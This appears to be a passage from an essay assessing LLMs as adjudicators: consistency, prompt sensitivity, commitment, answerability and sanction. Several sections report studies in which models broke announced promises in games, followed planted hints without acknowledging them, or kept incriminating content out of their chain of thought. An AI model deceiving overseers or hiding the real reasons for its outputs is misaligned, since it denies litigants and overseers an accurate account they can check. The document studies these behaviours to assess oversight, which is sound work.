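If a tribunal issued a single ruling based on a three-to-two vote among five runs of a model, the parties wouldn't know that the model had nearly decided the other way. Appeal courts avoid this problem by publishing dissents. A tribunal could likewise publish the split, or send any divided case to a person. Five runs of one model are still a poor substitute for five judges, because they all use the same weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues applied majority voting to their contract answers, accuracy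 showed only a small and uncertain improvement, since many of the errors were the same in every run.

### How consistent are human judges?

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, discusses a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges were unanimous in only three cases about whether to send the defendant to prison. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random would have differed by an average of 3.8 years over the same defendant. Some judges were harsher than others in general, and judges also disagreed about which cases deserved harsher sentences. These two kinds of disagreement contributed about equally to the variation in sentences.

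Real asylum decisions show similar differences. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants' cases are unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

These studies compare different judges, whereas stability tests compare a model with itself. But for a litigant, the source of the variation matters less than whether another hearing would have ended differently. On that measure, the 2024 models do not look so bad. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose their 500 questions from cases because the judges had split two to one. In such a split, two of the three possible pairs of judges disagree, so a random pair would have disagreed 67 per cent of the time. Two runs of a model can't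 disagree more than 50 per cent of the time on average. This selection of cases favours the models, but the comparison still shows that some of the instability comes from the questions.

Replacing many judges with one model would remove the variation between judges and leave only the variation between runs of the model. Some advocates consider this the main attraction of AI judges. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) quotes the American lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who wrote that "dispersing the judicial power among so many different judges inevitably undermines predictability" and thinks the problem would disappear if a single AI decided every case.

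### When one model decides everywhere

A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score for stability, so a tribunal that chooses the most consistent model may not get the most accurate one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, six of the 28 answers that GPT-6 Astra never changed were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer more often, but only one of its 25 constant answers was wrong, and it was right more often overall (87 per cent, compared with 76).

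Errors that repeat also weaken appeals. If each judge errs independently in 10 per cent of cases, three appeal judges deciding by majority would err in 2.8 per cent. Three copies of a model that always repeats its errors would still err in 10 per cent, because they would uphold every wrong decision the model had originally made. Human judges share much of their training and outlook, so their errors are not fully independent, but the judges differ from one another far more than copies of a model do.

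Using a different developer's model for appeals might help less than expected. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, the three models agreed with each other 70 to 79 per cent of the time but agreed with the real courts only 46 to 54 per cent of the time. Similar training may have given the models similar leanings. Or o1's summaries may have made one side look stronger than it did in the full record, in which case the models were right to agree.

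Using one model would also change who is affected by errors. With many judges, an applicant from a disfavoured group may get a fair one. If one model decided every case, a bias like the longer sentences that JudiFair found for people registered in rural areas would affect everyone in the group. Higher courts would also lose the conflicting lower-court rulings that show them where the law is unclear. But a uniform error is easier to correct once someone has found it, because a tribunal can change one model's instructions in a day, whereas changing the habits of several hundred judges takes years.

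### The same norm in different cases

A model can apply the same norm in every case and still decide wrongly because the norm is wrong, as GPT-4.1's errors in the car accident experiment showed. An examiner therefore has to check which norm a model applies as well as whether it applies that norm uniformly.

That norm can depend on the model's instructions. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the facts and central question of 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Without further guidance, the models sided with the majority 91 per cent of the time, perhaps partly because they remembered the published decisions. Zheng and colleagues then described an unnamed justice's legal philosophy and asked how that justice would decide. When the justice had dissented, the models chose the dissenting answer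 41 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent without the description.

The result suggests that a short description of a judicial philosophy can change a model's answer on the same facts, although predicting a justice's vote is different from deciding a case. A tribunal that wants one approach to interpretation would have to write it down, and whoever wrote it would hold some of the power that judges now exercise case by case.

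A model that assigns blame as people do may also differ from them on what should follow from it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. On average, the models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models usually chose random selection, and the reason they gave was that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair.

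The same pattern appeared in stories about lung cancer treatment and hip replacements. Longer reasoning made most model families assign more responsibility, but did not bring their allocations closer to the human ones. Hosseini and colleagues infer that the gap reflects a stable normative commitment rather than a limit on the models' ability to process the case.

The models' position is coherent, since a person can hold smokers responsible for smoking and still think hospitals should not ration treatment by blame. The study is good evidence that the models apply one norm across many cases, but weaker evidence that they would keep to it, because the stories put no pressure on them to abandon it.

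In court, the law often determines what a judge must order after finding fault. A judge who finds that a driver negligently injured a cyclist must normally order compensation, even if the judge would rather not. The kidney stories contained no such rule, so they don't show whether a model would refuse to apply one. An examiner could add a rule requiring a particular order whenever the model finds fault, then count the judgments in which the model finds fault but doesn't make the order.

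### How the question is put

A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. Grimmelmann and colleagues examine a Florida divorce in which millions of dollars depended on the length of the marriage. The prenuptial agreement measured it up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors who favour using LLMs to interpret contracts, had asked an early OpenAI model which filing counted. It gave "second" a probability of 94.72 per cent and "first" 0.68 per cent.

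OpenAI then withdrew that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to its successor, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The answer also depended on how the successor began its sentence. If it wrote "the … filing", "first" was twice as likely to fill the gap, but if it wrote "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely. A choice of phrase with no legal significance can therefore affect the word that decides the case.

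These models are old, and current ones usually work through a problem at length before answering, but choosing a format is still difficult. A tribunal could require a one-word answer to make the results more regular. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that this only commits the tribunal to one arbitrary phrasing and hides the results other phrasings would have produced. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue more broadly in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that consulting an LLM about the meaning of a law does not remove a judge's discretion. Someone asking whether a pushchair is a "vehicle" could have the model estimate what share of the public would say so, or could measure how closely the model associates the two words. Choosing between these methods requires a judgment about what legal meaning is.

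Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault in 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about as many as rerunning the unedited text would. Retelling the story from another point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3 per cent.

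In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink tea when caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

The format of the task also affected the verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of them, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, a separate text that sets a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5 per cent. When the models received only the story, without instructions to judge it, they blamed the narrator 9.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.2 per cent when they had to give a verdict first. Across the three alternative formats, 35.7 per cent of the verdicts stayed the same.

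That last figure probably overstates the problem. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, which another model then sorted into verdicts. Two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66 per cent of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than anything else they tested, but their test of format used equal numbers of each type of verdict. Shared-blame and no-blame cases, which are the least stable, therefore made up a larger share of that test than of the full set of disputes.

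Models built to reason at length were not clearly more consistent. Four of them, all now superseded, changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts in the same sample. No law governs the Reddit disputes, and format would matter less under a clear statute. Still, *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found unstable answers in legal interpretation too. A tribunal should at least set the format before it sees any cases, so that nobody can choose one that favours a party.

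### Keeping to a norm under pressure

Much of the evidence on whether models keep their commitments comes from games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), players publicly announced a move before choosing one. Leading models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. In games with two possible moves, they did so more than 70 per cent of the time when it would benefit them. Their written reasoning usually did not mention that they were breaking a promise.

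*When Agents Lie* (2026) followed models over ten rounds and found that how often they kept their word depended heavily on the game. In a game about paying into a shared fund, a Claude model broke its word every time in the first round but only 8 per cent of the time in the last. In a game where one player must volunteer for an unpleasant task, it broke its word about 60 per cent of the time throughout. A GPT model broke its word 29 per cent of the time in the volunteering game and 97 per cent of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill.

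These results show that a model's stated plans are poor evidence of what it will do, and that good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. They leave open whether the same models would abandon a legal rule, since an announcement in a game binds nobody and an honest person may bluff at poker.

A test for an adjudicator could start with one of the model's own rulings, for example that Saturday is a working day. An examiner gives the model that ruling and a new case in which following it would make a disabled tenant lose her home. The model could follow the ruling, explain why this case is different, or openly overrule itself and give reasons. Any of these would be compatible with commitment to the norm. If it left Saturday out of the count without mentioning the earlier ruling, it would have abandoned the norm. The examiner should also run the case with an unsympathetic tenant,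 to check whether sympathy caused the departure, and with a government department that stands to lose money.

Sometimes a model can't keep a commitment because of how its operators have set it up. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things their deployment makes impossible. It draws on the philosopher John Searle's account of promising, in which a promise is defective if the speaker cannot do what was promised. For example, an AI adjudicator might write that it will take the same approach in future cases. If it has no access to its past rulings, that promise is defective, even if the model would hold firmly to the approach once it knew about it. A tribunal can solve this by giving the model a record of its past rulings.

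### When the model is gone before the appeal

A developer may retrain or replace a model before an appeal against its ruling reaches a court. *What is it like to be a Judge*, a preprint, calls this the versioning problem and treats it as a decisive objection to AI judges. The preprint argues that a human judge brings the same conscience to a lifetime of rulings, whereas a replaced model can no longer have obligations to anyone.

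If the argument requires the original judge to be available, it also counts against human courts. Judges sometimes retire or die before appeals are heard, and their rulings remain valid. An appeal court normally works from the record and the written reasons, without questioning the judge. The law and the court's earlier decisions bind the next judge, and a new version of a model could receive both.

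Replacing a model still causes practical problems. An appellant who suspects that an irrelevant fact affected the ruling might want to change that fact and run the case again, which requires the old version. In the Florida divorce example, nobody can now repeat the original test, and the successor gives the opposite answer. Two neighbours with identical claims might also get different rulings because one filed before an update and the other after it. New human judges bring new views too, but they usually arrive a few at a time, whereas if one model handled every case, an update would be like replacing every judge at once.

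A tribunal could require the developer to store each version of the AI, with its instructions and settings, until the last appeal has ended. An appeal court could then return a case to the same decision-maker in the same state, which is impossible with a human judge. But storing old versions doesn't make new ones agree with them, so the tribunal would need to retest after each update and decide openly which earlier rulings the new version should follow.

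### Commitment without consciousness

The preprint also claims that commitment requires a conscience, which a stored copy would not supply. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reject a similar claim in *Artificial Persons*, a paper about whether AI systems without feelings could be persons. They start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens must be able to act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Someone who obeys a principle only while it is convenient acts merely in accordance with it.

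Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could act from a principle without being conscious, even though the difference between doing so and complying opportunistically seems to lie in motives. They say Rawls cared about this difference because opportunistic compliance is fragile and ends when circumstances change. On their reading, acting from a principle means being disposed to follow it across the full range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would be advantageous. Consciousness may produce that disposition in people, but training or a written set of principles could produce it in a machine. They also mention software that monitors a system and blocks actions that break the rules.

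They think such a commitment would be easier to test in a machine than in a person. A researcher could put the same system in the majority and then in the minority in a vote, and see whether it applied the same principle when that went against its interests. They acknowledge that a system might recognise a test and behave differently in use. They also say that current AI systems lack the capacities of a person, and that these capacities require a system to persist over time.

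A tribunal can accept the argument about commitment without deciding who is a person. But blocking software is the least convincing basis for commitment among the mechanisms listed. If a clerk tore up every judgment that broke a certain rule, the court would comply with the rule, but the judge would be no more committed to it. The clerk would also miss any breach that nobody had thought to look for. Training and written principles can at least influence how a system handles a case that nobody foresaw.

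An adjudicator needs robust commitments, but it must also be open to revising them for good reasons. Training could make a system keep to its reading of a statute even after a better argument, or a ruling from a higher court, had shown that reading to be wrong. That system would pass Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's test and still be a bad judge. An examiner should therefore check that the system keeps to a norm despite sympathy, threats or self-interest, but revises it when given a relevant legal argument.

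### Promises and the judge's oath

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) propose the ability to make and keep promises as one possible criterion for treating an AI system as a natural person in law, but leave open whether any one criterion is necessary. Promising depends on another item on their list, persistent identity, because whoever makes a promise must still exist to keep it. They cite John Locke, who connected being the same person over time with being accountable.

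In their view, LLMs lack this kind of identity because one set of weights can run as billions of short-lived, overlapping instances, and a consistent personality across them is not enough. They think a robot with its own memory that could not be backed up would be an easier case.

Judges in many countries swear an oath when they take office, so it seems natural to require that an AI adjudicator also be able to make and keep commitments. Whether an LLM could do this depends on what is making the commitment. An instance that exists only for one case cannot promise anything about the next, but a particular version of the model, with its instructions and its record of rulings, lasts from case to case. One instance could adopt a reading of a statute and record it, and an examiner could check whether later instances follow it or openly revise it.

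If they did, lawyers could use past rulings to advise their clients, which is much of the practical value of a judge's promise. A litigant whom the system treated differently from earlier parties could also point to the record and ask for the same treatment. But there would be no one who had given their word and whom the litigant could blame for breaking it.

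## Can it give its real reasons and answer to those it judges?

Someone who loses a case can ask the adjudicator to justify the result. The philosopher Angela Smith, in *Deep Responsibility*, says that a person is responsible for something if it would make sense to ask her for the reasons that justify it. A gardener can ask a neighbour why he dug up her lawn. If a fox dug it up, she could fence the fox out, but it would make no sense to ask for its reasons. This demand for reasons is central to answerability, and it can apply to a person who has no good answer.

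It is unclear whether an LLM can answer to the people it judges. If a litigant asks it to justify a ruling, it will produce reasons like those a judge gives, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with how it reached the ruling.

The philosopher David Shoemaker argues in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that theories like Smith's merge different kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his later book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability her judgment, and accountability her regard for others. An agent may be responsible in one of these ways but not another. For example, a judge who miscounts the days before a deadline has judged badly without showing bad character or contempt for anyone. If Shoemaker is right, an AI system might be answerable for its rulings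 even if resenting or punishing it would be pointless.

An answerable adjudicator must state the reasons that led to its ruling and revise the ruling if someone shows that those reasons fail. Hannah Tierney's question in *How Can We Answer for Answerability?* illustrates the need for revision: how can we hold people answerable if asking for their reasons never makes them see their errors?

Requiring the actual reasons is more controversial. *Answerability without reasons* argues that when we treat people as answerable, we mainly care whether they met a practical standard. On that view, a tenant can hold an adjudicator answerable for misreading a statute, whatever caused the misreading. But some standards for judges concern a judge's reasons for a ruling. A judge who rules for a friend out of friendship breaks the standard of impartiality even if the friend deserved to win, and nobody can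 check whether a judge met that standard without knowing the actual reasons.

### What the stated reasons are for

In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (1999), the English Court of Appeal ordered a new trial because a judge had preferred one side's experts without saying why. It held that fairness requires that the losing party know why they lost, and that without reasons they cannot tell whether they have grounds for an appeal. It added that having to give reasons makes a judge think more carefully. Published reasons also tell other people how the law is likely to apply to them.

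Stated reasons can still serve some of these purposes if they are sound but did not produce the result. Suppose an AI adjudicator dismisses a tenant's claim because she filed it late. The law allows the dismissal but also lets the adjudicator excuse a short delay, and the system would have excused hers if her landlord had not been a famous company.

Other tenants still learn from the ruling that late claims can fail. But a lawyer who relies on it will wrongly predict the result of the next late claim against an obscure landlord. An appeal court can check whether the system read the deadline correctly, but it cannot correct the influence of the landlord's fame, because the ruling does not mention that fame.

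The justification the tenant receives is worth having. If the law had required this result, she would have lost anyway. But the law allowed either result, and she never had a chance to answer the consideration that defeated her. Sound reasons offer little protection in such cases because they can be given for either side. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models gave conflicting answers to the same appeal, the legal expert found no unsound analysis in either.

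Having to give reasons constrains a decision-maker only if the reasons can still change the result. Judges sometimes change the ruling they had in mind because they cannot write a convincing opinion for it. Writing reasons does not constrain a model in this way if it settles on a result first and could justify the opposite result equally well.

### Planting a reason

Researchers usually don't know the real reasons for a model's answer, so they plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. Then they ask it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The basic measure is

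faithfulness = switches that the reasoning attributes to the hint / all switches to the hinted option

If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, faithfulness is 25 per cent. Some researchers also correct for answers that would have changed by chance.

Anthropic published the best-known result in 2025, from a test that used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and a line of computer code that appeared to reveal how the answer would be graded. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

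Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for a ByteDance model to 89.9 per cent for a DeepSeek model. The lowest rate of acknowledgement, 35.5 per cent, was for sticking to an answer already attributed to the model.

Young also found words referring to the hints in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. The gap still matters for a court because the parties would normally see only the final text.

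### Newer models

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a test of 30 models, run with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. All 30 models sometimes followed wrong hints, and Claude Fable 5 did so more than any other Claude model. These results contradict Anthropic's earlier statement that its recent models no longer followed hints often enough for the test to be useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely acknowledged doing so.

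The models were less open about hints that pointed to the right answer than about hints that pointed to a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Because some models might have found the right answer unaided, the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. The gap fell to 19 points but remained in all 30 models.

A likely reason models disclose hints towards right answers less often is that a right answer comes with a good argument, which the model can give instead of mentioning the hint. Hard legal cases offer good arguments for both sides, so this lower rate is probably the better guide to how a model would explain a ruling that an improper influence had tipped.

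The exact rates are uncertain. Claude 3 Opus found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8 did when both graded the same reasoning, and the researchers could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. For the newest closed models, they could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out an acknowledgement the model had made.

Unlike in these tests, the improper influence in a case file usually sits in a document, and nobody labels it as a hint. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's political or ethical leanings, either in the user's message or in a document retrieved by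 a tool. Some versions summarised the leaning, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history.

Their main measure combines how often answers follow the preference, *F*, with how often the reasoning for those answers states the decision to do so, *V*:

silent adoption = *F* × (1 − *V*)

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those don't acknowledge it in the reasoning, silent adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher in all 15 models when the preference came from a retrieved document. Some of that gap may be coincidence, because the measure also counts answers where the model ignored the document and happened to take the same side.

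Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. A tribunal could not rely on such an instruction to reveal hidden influences.

Chains of thought are more revealing when a model has to write to work something out. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable* reports that 11 models often followed simple hints without saying so, but seldom did this when using the hint required a calculation. A system that had to add up disputed invoices would therefore probably show the sum. A party's fame or an applicant's accent requires no working out, so it could affect the ruling without appearing in the reasoning.

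Disclosure does not necessarily improve as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Is leaving out a reason the same as giving a false one?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought may fail to mention a hint because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful. A model carries out many computations in parallel, so any written account of them has to leave some out. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that the written steps are often more than a justification made up afterwards, since the hint may steer the reasoning as the model writes it.

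Both points make the evidence less damning. If the written steps partly determine the answer, a party who refutes one of them may change the result. But a judgment can leave out a great deal and still be honest only if it includes the consideration that decided the case. In the planted-hint tests, the model leaves out the hint that changed its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) applies this worry to law, where a model may write plausible legal reasoning that masks a bias from its training data.

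Training may encourage the omission. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) points out that developers reward models for giving reasons that human evaluators find good and safe, so models learn what counts as an acceptable explanation. Training on judicial opinions would add to that pressure, because judges almost never admit to an improper motive in them.

### What researchers can see inside a model

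Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal activity, which might reveal its real reasons directly. So far it has given partial answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research finding that models had settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning. From such a finding, a tribunal would know that the later reasoning had not produced the ruling, but it would still not know what had produced it.

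*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three interpretability tools help to identify the causes of a model's behaviour. The researchers first found odd behaviour and changed the prompt until they could explain it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. The code called two quantities "max" and "min", but the one called "max" was not the highest number it could produce. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the quantities "a" and "b".

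They collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the original exchange, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. The first answered questions about that activity, the second described it in ordinary language, and the third broke it down into labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions.

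The tools usually detected both the relevant detail and the behaviour but missed the connection between them. The description-writing tool explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. In the tenant's case, such a tool might report that the system had registered the landlord's fame. Anyone would expect a system that had read the file to do so, and the report would not show that fame affected the ruling.

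The result does not rule out better methods. Karvonen and colleagues tested fairly small models and excluded techniques that alter a model's internal activity. Such techniques can be more informative, as in Kumar and Chopra's experiment on deference to sources. Tools like those that failed here have also helped find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

In another experiment, they trained each of two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and the other's. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. If larger models are the same, a system's explanation of its ruling deserves no more trust than an explanation from an outsider who has studied the system equally closely.

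### Grading the reasoning in human rights cases

Even reasons that did produce a ruling may be poor ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had people grade GPT-5.4's reasoning as well as its predictions in recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. In such cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society.

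The model received the facts and the relevant national law, then wrote an assessment and predicted whether the court had found a violation. One version of the instructions gave no guidance on how to reason, another set out an expert's description of the four steps, and another had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide. Three senior law students compared the assessments with the court's own.

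| Instructions | Average comprehensiveness (out of 5) | Predictions that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on reasoning | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps worked out from the official guide | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | – | 77% |

The expert's steps led to fuller reasoning but did not improve the predictions, which were at best barely better than always predicting a violation. The reasoning behind correct predictions scored an average of 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and the reasoning behind wrong ones scored 4.20. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. Their sample of 22 cases is too small to show that the two are unrelated, because the model was wrong in only four or five cases under each set of instructions. But it does show that an assessment can look thorough to trained readers and still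 reach the wrong result.

Raina and colleagues also call the reasoning shallow, which seems harsh given scores of around 4 out of 5. Their close reading of one case supports the criticism better. *Tergek v Türkiye* concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the material before it strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. That finding would have settled the case in the prisoner's favour, but the model moved on to the next step without making it. It had also relied on a Turkish court's finding, which a higher court had overturned.

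The European court held that the interference was lawful and proportionate, partly because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of copies for hidden messages. The court knew from the parties' submissions that lawfulness was undisputed, but the model was not given those submissions. Even so, the model's assessment contained a reason that should have decided the case and apparently did not.

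GPT-5.4 also produced hidden reasoning that was longer than its visible assessment, averaging between about 1,700 and 3,550 tokens per case depending on the instructions. OpenAI does not release this text, and when the model had no guidance on how to reason, even the summary was empty in half the cases. The students graded only the visible assessment. Raina and colleagues compare the hidden reasoning to a court's private deliberations, which the parties do not see.

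### Are human judges any better?

Eric Posner, who ran the sympathy experiments with Saran, raised the problem of hidden reasons in his April 2026 Ryerson Lecture. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said AI systems give plausible legal arguments, but it is unclear whether those arguments motivate their decisions. He also described a "paradox of the official story": models learn from published opinions, which often don't reflect how judges reach their decisions.

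One reply to the paradox is that human judges don't always give their real reasons either, as the unmentioned sympathy in the war-crimes experiment suggests. Psychologists have found the same thing outside court. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a study much like a planted-hint test. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

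If people often cannot report their real reasons, it would be unfair to reject an AI system just because it can't do so perfectly. But other people can question a human judge over many years. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about managers, who can ask a subordinate whether she sees why something matters and correct her if she doesn't. They argue that talking to an AI agent gives no such guarantee of changing how it is disposed to act.

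This advantage is smaller in court than in an office, because litigants cannot cross-examine a judge about how she reached her decision. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that courts should not probe the mental processes of a judge, and extended similar protection to a cabinet minister who had decided a case about fees. Instead, colleagues on a panel, appeal courts and critics do the questioning. A judge who learns that she tends to favour famous companies can watch for it in later cases. An LLM won't apply that lesson to its next case unless someone changes its instructions, its training or the record it receives, although one such change can correct every later case.

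The machine has an advantage over a human judge because a tribunal can run it again with one fact changed. Suppose the tenant suspects that her landlord's fame counted against her. The tribunal runs her file 50 times as it stands and 50 times with an unknown company's name in place of the landlord's. If she loses 45 times with the famous name and 20 times without it, the name made a large difference, whatever written reasons the machine gave.

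Reruns work only if someone thinks of the right fact to change. A new name may also suggest other differences, such as the landlord's wealth, and a weak influence may take hundreds of runs to detect. The tenant would also need a right to demand the test, since she could not run it herself without access to the system. Still, Karvonen and colleagues' investigations cost about $1 to $2 each and often found causes nobody had known in advance. Long case files would cost more, but probably much less than an appeal.

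The comparison with human judges is fair as far as self-knowledge goes, but it does not excuse a tribunal for relying only on the system's written reasons. The tribunal can check an AI system by rerunning it, which it could never do with a judge, and it would need a good reason not to. Posner gives a different reason for preferring a person in very close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People could also argue about a model's ruling, and reruns would give them better evidence, but there would be no one who made the choice and could take part in the argument.

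### Revising a ruling when its reasons fail

A rerun shows the tenant what influenced the system, but that is someone else's finding, not the system's answer to her. To answer her, the system would have to reconsider when she refutes its reasons. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, gives public requirements for this that do not depend on whether a machine understands anything: reasons that someone can state, a procedure for letting counterexamples change the judgment, a way to withdraw the judgment, and a person or structure that bears the consequences. Jing is writing about scholarship, but courts already have versions of all of these.

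If a model changes its position when challenged, that is weak evidence that it can answer to the people it judges, because it may give way to any objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did this when Suttle and Lillis tested it in conversation. An examiner has to find out whether the model changes its position because the objection is sound.

Suppose a system rules against a tenant because her landlord posted a notice on 3 March, and an examiner then supplies a postal record showing that the landlord never sent it. The system could properly reverse the ruling, or uphold it on a separate ground that it had already stated. But if it upholds the ruling on a new ground, and finds another whenever the examiner refutes the last one, its stated reasons probably never affected the ruling. The examiner should also try an objection that is just as long and confident but gives no reason to doubt that the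 notice was sent. This objection should not change the ruling.

Courts usually cannot reopen a final ruling whenever a party finds a better argument, so a tribunal would need to allow time for such challenges before the ruling takes effect. It could send both parties a draft, let each respond, and give the system both responses together, so that the loser's objection is not simply the last thing it reads.

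## Must an adjudicator be open to sanction?

A tenant who has heard the real reasons for a ruling and failed to get it changed may still feel that someone should face consequences for deciding badly. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can ask it for information about its actions, discuss that information with it and sanction it. By this definition, an AI system that explained and revised its rulings perfectly would not be accountable if nobody could sanction it.

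Whether anyone can sanction a machine depends on what the sanction should achieve. Removal keeps an official from deciding more cases even if the official does not mind it, but a fine cannot deter someone who is indifferent to money.

### What sanctions are for

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, philosophers usually defend criminal punishment as a way to reduce crime or as something offenders deserve, and some emphasise that it expresses censure. Sanctions on judges serve the same purposes, and they also assure the parties that nobody can abuse the office without consequence. Each purpose requires something different of the sanctioned party.

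| Purpose | Intended effect | What the sanctioned party must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The threat of a penalty discourages misconduct | Able to foresee the penalty, and motivated to avoid it |
| Desert | A wrongdoer bears a burden that fits the wrong | Culpable, with interests that a penalty can set back |
| Removal | A bad decider decides no more cases | Removable |
| Condemnation | The public declares the conduct wrong | Able to understand blame, if the message is meant for the wrongdoer |
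| Assurance | Parties can trust the office | Under the control of someone who will act on failures |

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses condemnation, unlike "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets and demotions. Similarly, a court does not condemn a judge with a failing memory when it stops assigning her cases.

Withdrawing a faulty model would achieve little if the developer replaced it with a version that had the same fault. Similarly, according to the encyclopedia, locking up drug dealers does not appear to reduce drug crime, because other dealers quickly replace them.

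### The missing culprit

In *Killer robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that nobody can punish a machine. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming the programmers is unfair because they could not predict everything the aircraft would learn, and they may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets. If the aircraft really chooses its own targets, it is also unfair to blame the commanding officer.

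The only remaining candidate for punishment is the aircraft itself. An army could confine, damage or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that other people find morally compelling. Friction in its gears would not count as such suffering. If the aircraft turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had wronged it and owed it compensation. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

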